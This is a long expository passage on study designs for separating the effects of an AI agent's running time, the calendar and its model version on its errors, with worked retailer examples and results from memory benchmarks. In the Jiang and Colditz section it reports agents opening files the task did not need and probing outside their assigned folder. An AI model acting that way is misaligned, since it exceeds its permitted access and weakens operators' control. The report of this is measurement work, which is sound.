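Economists have used the same idea to study how quickly AI models lose market share. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales of model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. The typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period.

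The usual regression could not divide this decline between a version's age and the calendar because of the age-period-cohort identity. Zhang and colleagues replaced the calendar with measures of the market share gained by newer rival versions and by the developer's own newer versions, and of price changes among older versions. With age alone in the regression, the logarithm of a version's market share fell by 0.061 a week, which means the share fell by about 6%. With the market measures included, the weekly decline associated with age was 0.035, or about 3.4% of the share.

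They attribute the remaining decline to noise in the weekly market measures. A noisy proxy absorbs only part of the effect of the cause it represents, and some of the rest can appear as an effect of age. They do not read the decline as deterioration, because a version's weights are fixed at release and can't wear out.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues prefer to calculate each contribution directly from their model of demand. They attribute 84% of the first-year decline of leading versions to newer rivals, 14% to the developer's own newer versions, and only 1% to a residual specific to the version. But the calculation compares versions with a reference group of older ones whose prices have not changed, and the residual depends on how old those reference versions must be. It is 1% with a minimum age of 26 weeks and 56% with a minimum of a year, although no version in the first year of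 data was old enough to meet the one-year minimum.

This study measures market share, not behavior. A version can lose most of its customers while answering every question as well as it did on its first day, so the age coefficient does not measure drift. The argument about deterioration doesn't apply to agents either. An agent's weights may be fixed, but its stored state changes, so an effect of running time that remains after adjusting for the calendar could be real, or it could come from noisy proxies. If the retailer estimates refund requests from a small sample of conversations, α may include some of the effect of those requests.

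Service can change even when a model's weights don't, as the Anthropic and Codex faults showed. Zhang and colleagues checked whether some aspects of service could explain why leading versions lost share. Adjusting for speed, delay, price and the number of companies hosting the model reduced the weekly decline only from 0.069 to 0.066. None of these measures would detect a bug that made answers worse at the same speed and price.

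### Stored state for running time

Replacing running time with the changes it stands for is more promising for agents than for people. Aging affects a person through many biological and social processes, and no study can measure them all. If an agent's model and harness stay fixed, running time must affect it mostly through its stored state, which the operator can save in full. There are exceptions outside the agent, such as a login that expires after 90 days or customers who learn how to phrase their questions.

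A regression can't use the whole stored state, so it needs a few summary numbers, such as the count of entries, their average age, the number of rewrites or the share of entries that contradict current policy. The count alone is unlikely to be enough, because two agents with 5,000 entries each may have very different notes. After including these measures, the retailer can check whether errors still vary nonlinearly with running time. As with the calendar, this check can't detect a linear effect that the measures miss.

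Measures of stored state also tend to depend on more than running time. In Codex, when a session nearly fills the amount of text the model can take in, the harness asks the model to summarize the conversation and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Tibo reports tests in which performance fell as the number of compactions in a session increased, so compactions could stand in for a session's running time. But the percentage of sessions using compaction also rose over calendar time, even though the distribution of session lengths had been fairly steady in recent weeks. Substituting compactions for running time would therefore attribute some of the calendar period's effect to running time.

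### Following the causes through a diagram

Winship and Harding (2008), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age-Period-Cohort Models*, developed a method for causes that depend on more than one date. It also allows a date to act through several causes. An analyst first draws a diagram with an arrow for each effect. Here is one for the retailer, with memory rewrites as the measure of stored state:

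```
running time ─────► memory rewrites ──► errors ◄── start date
                          ▲               ▲
                          │               │
                    calendar period ──────┘
```

Each missing arrow represents an assumption. Running time has no arrow directly to errors, so it affects them only through rewrites. The start date has no arrow to rewrites, so launching an agent later does not in itself change how often it rewrites its notes. The calendar period can affect errors directly, and also through rewrites, because agents produce more notes in a busy month.

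The retailer can then fit two regressions, where $W$ is the number of rewrites and the other symbols for dates and errors are as before:

$$W = \omega + \rho a + \eta p + u$$

$$Y = \mu + \beta W + \pi' p + \gamma s + \varepsilon$$

Each regression contains only two of the three dates, so both can be estimated despite the identity. The effect of running time is the number of rewrites it adds each month multiplied by the errors each rewrite adds, so α = ρβ. The calendar's total effect is its direct effect plus its effect through rewrites, so π = π′ + ηβ. This reasoning uses the front-door criterion, a rule from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams.

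The estimate of β comes from $u$, the differences in rewrites among agents with the same dates. Suppose each agent in the retailer's original table rewrites its notes 60 times a month, and an agent with 30 more rewrites than others launched on the same day makes 1 more error per 100. Running time then adds 60/30 = 2 errors per 100 each month. With that value, the retailer's two sums give π = 1 and γ = 0, which is the mixed-causes explanation.

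This answer depends on the diagram being correct. If expired logins, which the diagram omits, add another half an error for each month of running time, the true values are α = 2.5, π = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. Omitting that arrow shifts the three slopes just as the arbitrary number $v$ did earlier. An analyst who can't measure the missing cause may still be able to put bounds on its effect. If logins and similar causes add between zero and half an error a month, α lies between 2 and 2.5, and running time accounts for most of each agent's decline in either case.

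Winship and Harding took a similar step in their study of political alienation among Americans. As Fosse and Winship describe it, their diagram included cohort size, church attendance, education, employment status, the unemployment rate, Watergate and whether the president was a Republican. They left out the effect of birth cohort on church attendance because including it would have brought back the dependence among the dates. When they tried plausible values for that effect, they obtained narrow bounds. They still concluded that period effects were the most important.

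The data could also have contradicted their model, which had 62 degrees of freedom. That means it placed 62 more restrictions on the data than it needed to produce an answer, and it still fit very well. A retailer can run a similar check by measuring several causes and leaving out arrows that it has good reason to exclude. If the model then fits poorly, at least one assumption is wrong, though a good fit doesn't prove the diagram right.

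Bijlsma and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age-Period-Cohort Models*, tested the method on simulated data resembling cardiovascular death records. They found that it could give biased estimates when the set of measured causes was incomplete, or when a cause depended on two dates but the analyst allowed for only one. The Codex compactions could create the second problem. Unmeasured factors that affected both a cause and the outcome were a third source of bias. For the retailer, difficult customers might lead an agent to rewrite its notes more often and to make more errors, so the rewrites would look more harmful than they are. Assigning customers at random would reduce this risk.

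They also extended the method beyond the linear and probit models that Winship and Harding had used. Their version allows for curved effects and handles generalized linear models, which include the usual models for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. Multiplying two coefficients no longer gives the total effect in such models, so they calculate it by simulation. The retailer would use the first regression to generate rewrites for agents with different running times, put those values into a model of whether each conversation contains an error, and compare the average error rates.

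## Experiments that separate running time from the calendar

Bounds and measured causes help an operator interpret existing records, but those records usually lack an agent that started late on an old version. The retailer can create such an agent, called a fresh-start control, by installing June's version with empty stored state in December. It then tests the control on the same day as an agent that has been running since June.

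### Four error rates

Suppose the retailer also uses agents to settle warranty claims, which are harder than questions about orders. Version 1 was current in June and Version 2 in December. The table gives the share of test tasks that each agent got wrong.

| Agent | June | December |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, started in June | 10% | 22% |
| Version 1, started in December | | 16% |
| Version 2, started in December | | 12% |

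The 16% comes from the fresh-start control, and three subtractions use it:

- **Calendar period:** 16 − 10 = 6 points. Both agents were new and on Version 1, but one faced June's conditions and the other December's.
- **Running time:** 22 − 16 = 6 points. The version and the date were the same, but one agent had been running for six months.
- **Starting version:** 16 − 12 = 4 points. Both agents were new in December, and Version 2 made fewer errors.

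The control lets the retailer predict that a reset will lower the June agent's error rate to 16%, and that a reset combined with a move to Version 2 will lower it to 12%. Neither step removes the 6 points that come from December's conditions. Without the control, the retailer would know only that the June agent's error rate had risen by 12 points, that a new agent on Version 2 had an error rate 10 points lower than the June agent's, and that new agents' error rate was 2 points higher in December than in June.

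The age-period-cohort identity still holds for the control, but its start date no longer determines its version. Let γ now stand for any effect that the start date has when the version stays the same. Over six months, the first two subtractions give

$$6(\pi + \gamma) = 6, \qquad 6(\alpha - \gamma) = 6$$

These two equations still contain three unknown slopes. The retailer can solve them by assuming that the start date matters only through the version and the stored state. Then γ is zero, and α and π are each 1 point a month.

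This assumption would be absurd for people, because birth year affects schooling, diet, work and much else. It is far more reasonable for two installations of the same files with nothing in memory, though it can still fail. Suppose the retailer's staff have become better at setting up agents, so that each month's delay in launching lowers error by half a point. Then γ is −0.5, and the calendar accounts for 9 points instead of 6, leaving only 3 for running time. Reusing June's saved setup without changes would prevent this problem.

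A provider may also have altered the model behind an unchanged name. To check, the retailer can give the December installation the archived June tasks, with June's policies and tool responses. If the model is unchanged, the installation should again get about 10% wrong. If it gets 12% wrong, a change in the model probably explains some of the apparent calendar effect.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

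A difference of 6 points is easy to miss in a small test. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues give the usual formula for comparing two proportions in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026). With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of tasks in each arm of the experiment is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

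The 5% level means that the test raises a false alarm in 5% of studies where there is no difference. Power of 80% means that it detects a true difference of the stated size in 80% of studies. For error rates of 16% and 22%,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1344 + 0.1716)}{0.0036} \approx 670$$

The retailer therefore needs about 670 independent tasks for the long-running agents and another 670 for the fresh ones.

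Tasks are not independent if one agent does many of them. An agent with a misleading note may repeat the same mistake, so its twentieth task adds less information than its first. Multiplying $n$ by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, corrects for this, where $m$ is the number of tasks per agent and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same agent. With 20 tasks per agent and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each arm needs about 1,300 tasks, or 65 agents.

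Giving each agent more tasks reduces the number of agents needed, but only up to a point. With 200 tasks per agent, the retailer would still need 37 agents per arm, and no number of tasks would bring that below 34. A retailer with a single old agent can learn whether to reset it by testing 670 independent tasks on copies of it, but this won't show how the retailer's agents age in general.

The comparison between versions needs its own sample-size calculation. Detecting the difference between 16% and 12% takes about 1,180 independent tasks per arm, so a study sized to detect the effect of running time could easily miss the advantage of Version 2.

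Giving an old agent and its fresh counterpart the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them. Suppose both fail on 12% of tasks, only the old one fails on another 10%, and only the fresh one fails on another 4%. Their error rates are then 22% and 16%, and about 300 paired tasks are enough to detect the difference, because difficult tasks count equally against both agents.

Tests of this size are feasible. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a pilot followed by a preregistered experiment with 13,500 runs, covering three models, three subject areas and three levels of difficulty. The retailer's two arms of 1,300 tasks each total about a fifth of that.

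### Choosing a design

The fresh-start control is one of six designs that an operator can use alone or together.

| Design | Procedure | What it isolates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-start control | Test an old agent and a new one on the same version and date | Running time | Start date matters only through version and stored state |
| Staggered starts | Launch one version on several dates and test every agent on each later date | The month-by-month course of running time and calendar effects | As above, and the installed version stays the same |
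| Several versions, one start date | Launch all versions together and assign tasks at random | Starting version | The versions differ only in ways the operator has recorded |
| Random resets | Clear the stored state of randomly chosen agents | Accumulated state during live work | Resetting one agent does not affect the others |
| Copies in different environments | Load one snapshot into two or more environments | The environment, with the same initial stored state | The copies behave like the original |
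| Replay | Run an agent through recorded or generated months at high speed | Running time without a change of date | The effect depends on work done, not on days elapsed |

### Staggered and simultaneous starts

If the retailer launches Version 1 in June, August, October and December, it can test agents with six, four, two and zero months of running time on the same December day. The results show whether errors build up steadily with running time or level off. Comparing the four groups' error rates at launch shows how the calendar effect changed from June to December.

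This schedule also provides several estimates of the same effect. To measure two months of running time, the retailer can compare June's agents with new ones in August, August's with new ones in October, and October's with new ones in December. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, combine such comparisons for website users. With $Y_{s,d}$ as the average outcome on date $d$ for the group that started on date $s$, their estimate for a running time of $t$ is

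$$\hat\delta(t) = \sum_k w_k\left(Y_{k,\,k+t} - Y_{k+t,\,k+t}\right)$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are larger for the more precise comparisons. In 100 simulations, the average 95% interval was 0.38 wide, compared with 0.76 for a method that followed only the earliest start group.

Averaging the three comparisons makes sense only if two months of running have about the same effect in August as in December. If old notes do more harm during the holidays, the retailer should report the comparisons separately. The agents started in August also appear in two of the comparisons, once as the new group and once as the old one, so the retailer should calculate the interval by resampling whole agents.

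Medical researchers use staggered starts in stepped-wedge trials, in which hospitals or other groups all begin without a treatment and adopt it on randomly chosen dates. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) distinguishes two ways the treatment's effect can change. It may change with time since adoption, as hospital staff get better at giving the treatment, or with calendar time, as a heat stroke treatment might work better at some times of year. An analyst who chooses the wrong time scale can get an estimate with the wrong sign, even with unlimited data.

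The retailer would face the same choice if it added long-term memory to its agents on random dates. The memory might become more useful as it fills up, or it might be most useful in December, when many customers return. The retailer should examine both possibilities and keep some agents without the memory until the end of the study, so that it always has a comparison group.

Starting several versions on the same date, as Jiang and Colditz did with nine models, lets researchers compare versions at the same running time and calendar date. It can't separate the effects of running time and date, because the two advance together. Suppose Version 1 goes from 10% to 22% over six months while another version goes from 8% to 14%. The gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 8, which is enough for the retailer to choose the second version. To find out whether that version keeps better notes or handles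 new conditions better, the retailer would also need a fresh-start control for each version in December.

### Random resets

A fresh-start control can run entirely on test tasks, but random resets let the retailer measure the effect of stored state in live work. On December 1, it clears the state of a randomly chosen half of its old agents, then compares the two halves over the following days. The choice is random because managers would otherwise reset the worst-performing agents. Measurement should start immediately, since the reset agents start accumulating new notes with their first claim.

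Resets also separate the age of an agent's notes from its time in service. In December, an agent that started in June and was reset in October has six months of service but only two months of notes. If a fully reset agent still makes more errors than a fresh one on the same tasks, the difference comes from something outside its stored state, such as an expired login.

The result of a reset depends on what it clears. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rewrote an agent's description of itself to make the agent quicker and more decisive, then let it accumulate memories under the new description. The agent's score on a scale for this style rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained. The experiment used only five test tasks and one model family, and another model did the grading. Still,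 it shows how an operator who restores only an agent's instructions could wrongly conclude that a reset doesn't work.

Working files can matter as much as notes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites results from ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one came with a clean repository and 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work. For coding agents, the retailer could assign note resets and repository resets separately, so that some agents have only their notes reset, some only their repository, some both and some neither.

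A reset also doesn't show whether an agent had trouble because of the content of its notes or the amount of them. Adding an arm with neutral notes of the same length can separate the two causes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of neutral-memory baseline to count only the additional harm from biased memories. The retailer should shorten its agent's memory if the agent does equally badly with neutral notes, and correct the notes if only the real ones cause errors.

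### Copies in different environments

Earlier, the retailer could not tell whether its web-shop agent made more mistakes because it had more experience or because of its customers. To isolate the customers' effect, the retailer can load one snapshot of the agent into several copies and randomly assign some to web-shop customers and the rest to trade customers. The copies begin with the same notes, so any systematic difference on the first day's tasks comes from the work. After that, each copy writes its own notes, so the difference also reflects what the copies have learned from their customers. Each customer group needs several copies, because copies doing the same work can still diverge by chance.

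The same method works within a conversation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's full state, including the dialogue, the tools and their data, just before the user replies. The system then starts each branch from that saved state with a different reply.

Copying alone doesn't make a comparison valid. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) defines a fork as a run that starts from a frozen state and changes one declared factor, and adds that researchers still have to account for repeated runs, controls and confounders. Some combinations of agent and environment are also unrealistic. A December agent placed in June's environment has notes on refund rules that don't exist yet, so its mistakes there may be weak evidence about June.

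The copy also has to be accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of a model, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored 24 saved states and compared each with the original run. With a tool failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 diverged, and with a rate of 20%, 20 did. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so a check that only compared copies would have missed the errors. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position, and saving it removed every divergence.

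None of these divergences changed the script's final score. The retailer wants an average error rate and can tolerate some differences between runs, as long as the copies aren't systematically better or worse than the original. It should decide in advance how large a difference in error rates it will accept, then run unaltered copies and the original agent on similar tasks.

### Replaying months in days

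Replay comes close to Bell's imaginary technology for aging someone without time passing. The retailer records six months of warranty claims and the tools' responses, then runs a fresh agent through them in a few days. If the retailer keeps the refund rules, order system and mix of claims as they were in June, the agent accumulates six months of notes in an unchanging environment. If the effects are additive, the agent's error rate should end at about 16%, the original 10% plus 6 points for running time.

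Generated histories give an experimenter more control. Zhu and colleagues' software can generate a history of up to about 240 sessions. The same settings always produce the same history, so different agents can receive identical ones. The researchers can change the history's length, the number of similar facts or the number of revisions while keeping the rest the same. They also ran pairs of agents through the same history and replaced the model that managed the memory in only one agent of each pair.

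*Testing Agentic Service Systems* requires only that a replay with the same starting snapshot and accepted events reach the same final state of the recorded world, not that it reproduce every word the model wrote. The harder problem is that recorded customers can't respond to anything new. If the replayed agent asks for a receipt and the original agent did not, the recording contains no answer. A simulated customer can answer, but the result then depends partly on how realistic the simulation is.

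The agent's clock also has to follow the recorded dates, or the agent may treat a claim from last week as six months late. Even then, a replay measures only the effects of running time that come from the agent's work. It would miss the effect of a real login expiring after 90 days, for example, unless the experimenter builds the expiry into the environment.

### Schaie's sequential designs

Psychologists tried to separate these effects by design decades ago. Studies that compared adults of different ages on one date disagreed with studies that followed the same adults over time about how mental abilities change with age. In 1965, K. Warner Schaie proposed combining such comparisons in three sequential strategies, which Masche and van Dulmen (2004), in *Advances in disentangling age, cohort, and time effects*, set out as follows:

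| Strategy | Comparisons it combines |
|---|---|
| Time-sequential | Different ages on one date; the same age on different dates |
| Cross-sequential | Different ages on one date; the same cohorts on different dates |
| Cohort-sequential | The same cohorts at different ages; different cohorts at the same age |

Each of these comparisons changes two of the three quantities at once, as on the Lexis diagram. Schaie proposed six decision rules for inferring the causes from the pattern of differences, but Adam proved them wrong in 1978.

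Paul Baltes objected in 1968 that the date of observation adds no information once age and cohort are known. In a 1975 paper, Schaie and Baltes agreed that two factors are enough to describe the data, although they thought all three might help explain it. Baltes's objection also applies to the retailer's logs, but not to the starting version, which the retailer can choose independently of the date.

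Schaie could add new groups of people at every round of testing, but he could not give someone born in 1950 the starting conditions of 1920. He also had to wait for people to age. As the psychologist Julia Rohrer writes in the LIFE Newsletter (2025), "it takes a year to age a year." Even a small cohort-sequential study, with three ages and two cohorts spaced five years apart, needs four rounds of testing over 15 years.

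People also drop out of long studies. *A cross-sequential study of age changes in cognitive behavior* (1968) tested 500 adults aged 20 to 70 and retested 302 of them seven years later. If those who had declined most were less likely to return, the results would understate the decline with age. An operator can avoid this loss by saving a snapshot of every agent before retiring it and testing copies later.

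### Google's comparison of new and long-exposed users

The closest precedent for the fresh-start control comes from Google, whose search advertising team wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. An ordinary experiment that showed more ads to some users could not answer this, because the immediate effect of the extra ads also changed with the seasons and with updates to the search system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that adjusting for such changes with statistical models was "basically impossible", because too many factors could matter and the effect was so small that the answer depended heavily on the model.

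The team instead showed one group of users the new ads every day for months. Each day, it also showed the same ads to a different random set of users, who normally saw the old ones. Both groups saw the same kind of ads under the same conditions on any given day, so a difference in how often they clicked came from their earlier exposure. This controls for the calendar in the same way as the retailer's comparison of 22% with 16%.

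The team also used a post-period, in which both groups went back to seeing identical ads after the experiment. Any remaining difference was a lasting effect of the ads they had seen during the experiment. An operator could use a post-period to compare two ways of writing notes. Half the agents would use each method for three months, and then all of them would switch to the same one. If the two groups' error rates still differ, the cause is the notes they have already written.

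Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. In response, Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by half.

Google could not copy a user or erase what a user had learned, so it had to compare large random groups of different people. It also identified users by browser cookies, which people can delete. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) that unstable cookies and the loss of some users can create apparent long-term effects. An agent's operator, by contrast, can keep a permanent identifier and test the same agent with and without its history.

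### Practical limits

**Retired versions.** A fresh-start control needs the old version, which the provider may withdraw. If the retailer knows the retirement date, it should run the control before then, even if the study is not finished. Without the control's 16% error rate, the retailer would have to go back to estimating bounds on the two effects. If it assumes that Version 2 is no worse than Version 1, a fresh Version 1 agent would have had an error rate of at least 12% in December. Running time then accounts for at most 10 of the 12 added points, and the calendar for at least 2. Keeping a model's downloadable weights avoids this problem, but the retailer must also keep the harness and the tools it depends on.

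Saving and restoring agents takes fairly little time and storage. For coding agents, *RippleCP* (2026) measured an average of 4.4 seconds to save a checkpoint, 9.7 seconds to restore one and 14 megabytes to store it. At those averages, snapshots of 65 agents would take less than a gigabyte, and 1,300 restorations would take about three and a half hours if run one after another. These checkpoints do not include running programs or open tool sessions, so a full copy could take more time or storage.

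Running the model is likely to be the larger expense, especially in replays. Zhu and colleagues' 200-session histories contain about 444,000 tokens each. Replaying histories of that length with 65 agents would take about 29 million tokens of dialogue, plus the notes that the agents write and reread.

**Privacy.** A warranty agent's notes may contain names, addresses and complaints, and every snapshot duplicates them. Copies should have the same access restrictions as the original and a fixed deletion date. If a customer asks the retailer to delete their data, the retailer needs to find it in the snapshots too. Replacing names with invented ones reduces the risk, but the agent may then confuse similar customers more or less often. The retailer should make the same replacements in the notes, the test tasks and the order system, and check on a small sample that the error rate stays about the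 same.

A copied agent may still have a working connection to the real payment system. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian* that ordinary sandbox snapshots cover local files and programs but not remote services. Restoring a sandbox therefore doesn't reverse a change the agent has made to a remote database. Their system records actions that can undo supported remote changes, but some actions can't be undone. For example, a customer may have read the agent's email by the time the test ends.

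The safest arrangement is a separate test version of each service, with payments and outgoing messages blocked. Both the copy and the fresh agent should use these test services, which should accept their requests and return realistic responses. The test data also has to match the copy's notes. If the notes record an approved claim that the test database doesn't contain, the copy may make mistakes that a fresh agent would not, and the retailer would wrongly count them as an effect of running time.

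## What runs with a fixed model have shown

Replay removes calendar effects from an experiment by giving an agent a history that doesn't depend on today's date. Several research groups have run similar experiments, with a fixed model and controlled work. They increased the number of sessions, tasks, steps or stored interactions, rather than following an agent for six months. A result for one of these kinds of running time may not hold for another.

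### AgingBench

Zhu and colleagues built their history generator for AgingBench, a test of how well an agent's memory holds up across sessions. Each history is a series of conversations between a user and an assistant in one of six settings, such as household budgeting or software planning. The generator puts facts in the conversations, then adds material that makes those facts harder to recall. In one history, the user gives their library membership number in session 1. In later sessions, the user mentions the membership numbers of an uncle, a cousin and ten other people.

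The main experiments ran for 50 sessions. The user stated all the facts in the first eight sessions, and the agent answered the same eight questions about them at each of ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. A fixed rule compared each answer with the known answer.

A calendar trend has no way into these results. The dates in the conversations are invented, and each history is the same in June as in December. The questions and correct answers at session 50 are those of session 8, and there is no grading model whose standards could change. The calendar slope π is therefore zero by design, and any fall in accuracy between the two checkpoints comes from running time. (The provider of a hosted model could still change it partway through a run.)

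AgingBench separates several ways in which memory can fail:

- **Compression:** the agent loses information when it writes or rewrites its memory. The retailer's agent might drop a customer's delivery instructions from a summary.
- **Interference:** the information is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out, so the agent quotes another customer's order.
- **Revision:** a value has changed, but the agent answers with an old one, such as last spring's refund deadline.

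A fourth mechanism, maintenance, covers operators' actions, such as replacing the model that writes the memory. Revision errors also depend on changes in the world, so AgingBench puts those changes on a fixed schedule and, for comparison, includes attributes that never change.

The table shows five of the ten memory systems. In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-4o mini and the second for the much newer GPT-6 Luna.

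| Memory system | Compression: facts missing at session 50 | Interference: fall in accuracy on stored facts | Revision: outdated answers at session 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG: stores every passage and searches them | 0%; 0% | 37 points; 37 points | 57%; 54% |
| MemoryOS: organizes dialogue into pages, summaries and a user profile | 0%; 0% | 35 points; 22 points | 87%; 85% |
| Self-managed: the model edits a notebook | 76%; 9% | 17 points; 3 points | 50%; 6% |
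| Summarize: rewrites a summary after every session | 88%; 56% | 15 points; 21 points | 56%; 13% |
| Consolidating: keeps the latest session and summarizes older ones | 88%; 97% | 16 points; 17 points | 19%; 4% |

The systems that store everything lose no facts but often retrieve the wrong entry. The consolidating memory gives few outdated answers but loses nearly every fact that the user stated only once. A retailer whose policies change often might reasonably choose the consolidating memory, while one whose customers expect it to remember old details might choose a system that stores everything.

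The newer model helps only where the model itself stores or finds the facts. The model writes the notebook, so a better model keeps far more facts in it. In naive RAG, a search index chooses the passages, and accuracy falls by the same 37 points with either model. The difference between models is greatest when the agent has no separate memory system and reads the whole history. In this setup, GPT-4o mini answered 8% of the fact questions correctly by session 50, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Luna and 97% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

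Only the interference column measures a change since session 8. The compression column also counts facts that the system never stored, which a reset would not fix. Small differences in the table mean little because each figure averages only 18 histories. For the summarizing system with GPT-6 Luna, the 21-point interference figure has a standard error of about 6 points.

The averages also hide sudden losses, which a straight-line slope α describes poorly. In one history, the user mentions a favorite cosmetics brand once, in session 4. The summarizing system with GPT-6 Luna kept that line until session 30, but as the summary grew, the line moved from 40% to 93% of the way through it. The system then cut the end of the summary to stay within its word limit, and the brand was gone by session 35. In the same history, GPT-4o mini's notebook lost 86 notes in a single update after session 24 and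 kept only five.

Some questions become harder as changes accumulate, even when no information is missing. In 200-session histories, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna how many different values an attribute had taken so far. With the full history in view, it was right 92% of the time for attributes with six versions and 6% of the time for those with 30. Accuracy on attributes that never changed stayed between 96% and 100%, so the length of the history alone doesn't explain the failure.

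### Locating an error in the memory

A wrong answer can arise when the agent writes a memory, retrieves it or uses it. To find out which, AgingBench repeats each question under three conditions:

1. The agent works normally, with accuracy $A_1$.
2. A perfect search hands it every relevant entry from its own memory, with accuracy $A_2$.
3. It receives the relevant passages of the original conversations, with accuracy $A_3$.

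The three errors are then

$$\text{retrieval} = A_2 - A_1, \qquad \text{writing} = A_3 - A_2, \qquad \text{use} = 1 - A_3$$

If the retailer's agent scores 60%, 85% and 95%, then 25 of its 40 points of error come from retrieval, 10 from writing and 5 from use. The perfect search also returns the competing entries without marking which is right, so the agent still has to choose.

One question from the benchmark shows why this is useful. The user's budgeting app works with one bank, and a friend's app works with another. At session 50, six of seven memory systems wrongly named the friend's bank. Three of them, including naive RAG, answered correctly once the perfect search supplied the right entries, so they needed better retrieval. The other three answered correctly only when they were given the original conversations. One of these, Mem0, had stored the names of both apps but nothing that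 linked the user's app to its bank.

This distinction affects whether the retailer should reset the agent. If the agent is failing to find good notes, a reset throws away notes that a better search could have found. If it is writing bad notes, a reset removes them, but the agent will probably write more.

The third condition makes the agent's job unusually easy because the agent receives the passages without the rest of its memory. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the same passages into what the agent had actually been reading, the use error for Mem0 rose from 4% at session 8 to 20% at session 50, compared with 2% at session 50 for the passages alone. They use the results to indicate which stage needs repair, not to divide the causes exactly.

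### When every agent does the same tasks in the same order

Jiang and Colditz followed their 200 agents through 18 data-analysis tasks, and in a second study they followed 106 agents on the same nine models through 20. Every agent worked in the same closed environment and carried a notebook from one task to the next. The researchers recorded two behaviors in each study:

| Behavior | Early tasks | Later tasks | Odds ratio per additional task (95% interval) |
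|---|---|---|---|
| Opening files the task did not need | 32% | 19% | 0.88 (0.85–0.90) |
| Probing outside the assigned folder | 17–19% throughout | 17–19% throughout | 0.98 (0.95–1.01) |
| Checking the data before analyzing it | 83% | 68% | 0.95 (0.93–0.96) |
| Giving a wrong or missing answer | 31% | 29% | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An odds ratio of 0.88 means the odds of opening an unneeded file fell by 12% with each task. Over the 17 steps from the first task to the last, the odds would fall to about a ninth of their starting value.

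These trends are precise, but the fixed task order still mixes experience with task content. Let $k$ be a task's position in the sequence, $\alpha$ the effect of one more task of experience, and $d_k$ the effect of the content of the task in that position. The log-odds of a behavior for agent $i$ are

$$\mu_i + \alpha k + d_k$$

Every agent did task $k$ in position $k$, so we can estimate only the sum $\alpha k + d_k$ from the records. Adding any number $v$ to $\alpha$ and subtracting $vk$ from each $d_k$ leaves every prediction the same, as a similar shift did for the retailer's three slopes.

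Task content may have affected the results of the second study. Agents that had checked their data more often were less likely to get the next answer wrong, with an odds ratio of 0.82 for each standard deviation of checking. Checking became less common over the 20 tasks, which should have led to more wrong answers, but wrong answers became slightly less common too. The later tasks may have been easier, or the agents may have learned which checks they could safely skip.

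Giving each agent the tasks in a random order would solve the problem. Each task would then come early for some agents and late for others, so researchers could use a regression to estimate the effects of position and content separately. With 200 agents and 18 tasks, about 11 agents would do each task in each position. If some tasks build on earlier ones, researchers could instead start fresh agents partway through the sequence and compare them with agents that had done the earlier tasks.

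Jiang and Colditz fixed the order of the tasks to give all agents the same opportunities at the same stage of their work. The fixed order doesn't bias comparisons between agents on the same task. For example, agents that had opened an unneeded file earlier in a task had about twice the odds of later probing outside their folder, after adjustment for model, task and number of commands. The order of the tasks can't explain that association, although unmeasured differences between agents could.

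### The same tasks with and without a reset

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of experience from that of task content by having agents do every task both in a fresh session and at its place in a long session, where the conversation and the agent's files carried over between tasks. The long sessions had up to 20 tasks from GAIA2, a test of personal assistants on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix problems in real software. A hard task late in the sequence is equally hard in the fresh session, so comparing the two keeps its difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of running time.

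On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 percentage points of their success rates in fresh sessions. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points, with similar losses on all three sets of tasks. The three models had been almost equally good at SWE-Bench Pro in fresh sessions, so an ordinary benchmark score would not have predicted which models would maintain their success rates.

A model can become less reliable even when its average score barely changes. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. A retailer that tested each task only once would have missed the second drop.

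All three models also came to write 20% to 60% less text per task. On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the conversation filled the models' context. Some of the drop came from efficient reuse of what they had learned, but agents also reused scripts with hidden faults, such as one that stopped after 130 contacts even when there were more. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so part of that gap may be due to differences in the tasks or models.

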